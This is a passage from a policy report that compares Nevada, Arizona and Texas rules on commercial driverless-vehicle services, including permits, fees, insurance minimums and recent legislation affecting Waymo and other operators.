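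A Texas city or other local body may make an agreement with a ride-hailing company about handling a large event, but it can't exclude the company's competitors and must offer them comparable terms. Nevada's robotaxi law has no such provision. A public body in Texas that wanted an arrangement like Waymo's at Allegiant Stadium would have to be ready to offer Tesla and Zoox a similar one.

Although Austin has no power to regulate autonomous vehicles, the city says it compiles incidents involving them and publishes them on a dashboard. The dashboard covers some of what the state's complaint page misses, such as a car that blocks a lane but hurts no one. Clark County could do the same now, because collecting reports from its own fire crews and residents would not require anything of Waymo.

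### Opening with 1,000 cars

A company with California's approval for a driverless van must still make every required filing to open a paid service in Nevada, Arizona or Texas. The approval is also of little use as evidence, because none of those three states asks for a safety case or a record of test miles. The federal label matters more, because the company needs either the label or a federal exemption in every state.

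| | Nevada | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drive empty | Self-certification to the DMV | Written statement and police plan | TxDMV authorisation and first-responder plan |
| To charge | Network company permit | Ride-hailing permit | Ride-hailing permit |
| State permit fees | $60,000, then a yearly assessment | $1,000 every three years | None for the authorisation; a yearly fee for the ride-hailing permit |
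| Insurance while waiting for a booking | 25/50/20 | 25/50/20 | 50/100/25 |
| Insurance on the way to a pickup | $1.5 million | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Insurance with a passenger aboard | $1.5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Car number 1,001 in the first year | Needs a higher limit | Needs no new permit | Goes on the company's list |

The Texas insurance figures are the ride-hailing minimums in chapter 1954 of the state's Insurance Code, as the legislature enacted them in 2015.

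Arizona law sets no waiting period after the company files its statement, so it could file the statement and police plan, register the vans and apply for the ride-hailing permit in the same week. If the department worked as fast as it did for Tesla, registering and insuring 1,000 vans would take longer than getting permission to use them.

Texas may not be much slower. May Mobility received its authorisation on 22 April 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut, one day after TxDMV announced it was taking applications. One case from the first week is weak evidence of the usual wait, and the company would also need its permit from the licensing agency.

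Waymo waited 65 days in Nevada from public notice to vote. Nevada's fee is sixty times Arizona's, but neither fee is likely to determine where a company launches, since 1,000 vans cost many millions of dollars. Nevada's assessment of up to $800,000 a year is a larger difference.

The insurance rules matter most to people outside the van. In the $2 million Spring Valley crash, with the van empty and on its way to a passenger, the minimum coverage would pay $1.5 million under Nevada's rules, $1 million under Texas's and $250,000 under Arizona's. If the van had no booking, it would pay $125,000 under Texas's rules and $70,000 under Nevada's or Arizona's.

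### Where the two states are heading

Texas has moved closer to Nevada by requiring a company to get approval from one state agency before it drives commercially and from another before it charges passengers. But its new law looks more like Arizona's than Nevada's. In February 2024, TxDOT (2024), a memo for a state task force, noted that Arizona let autonomous-vehicle companies operate under its ride-hailing law, and suggested looking at states with similar arrangements. The Texas legislature adopted the same approach the following year, with the same sequence of notice, correction and suspension. It didn't adopt Nevada's fleet limits or filed fares.

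Arizona has kept its 2021 system. A 2025 bill by Senator Bravo, SB 1466, would have been much stricter than Nevada's rules, forbidding companies to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles for revenue, according to LegiPlex's *Arizona Senate Bill SB1466* (2025). LegiPlex's summary may overstate the ban, since the bill kept a section allowing autonomous-vehicle networks to operate under the ride-hailing law. The bill's changes are not in the current statute, and Waymo had more than 700 cars in Arizona in December 2026. Legislators would now find it harder to vote for a ban than to keep a new service out, because a ban would close one that people in Phoenix have used for years.
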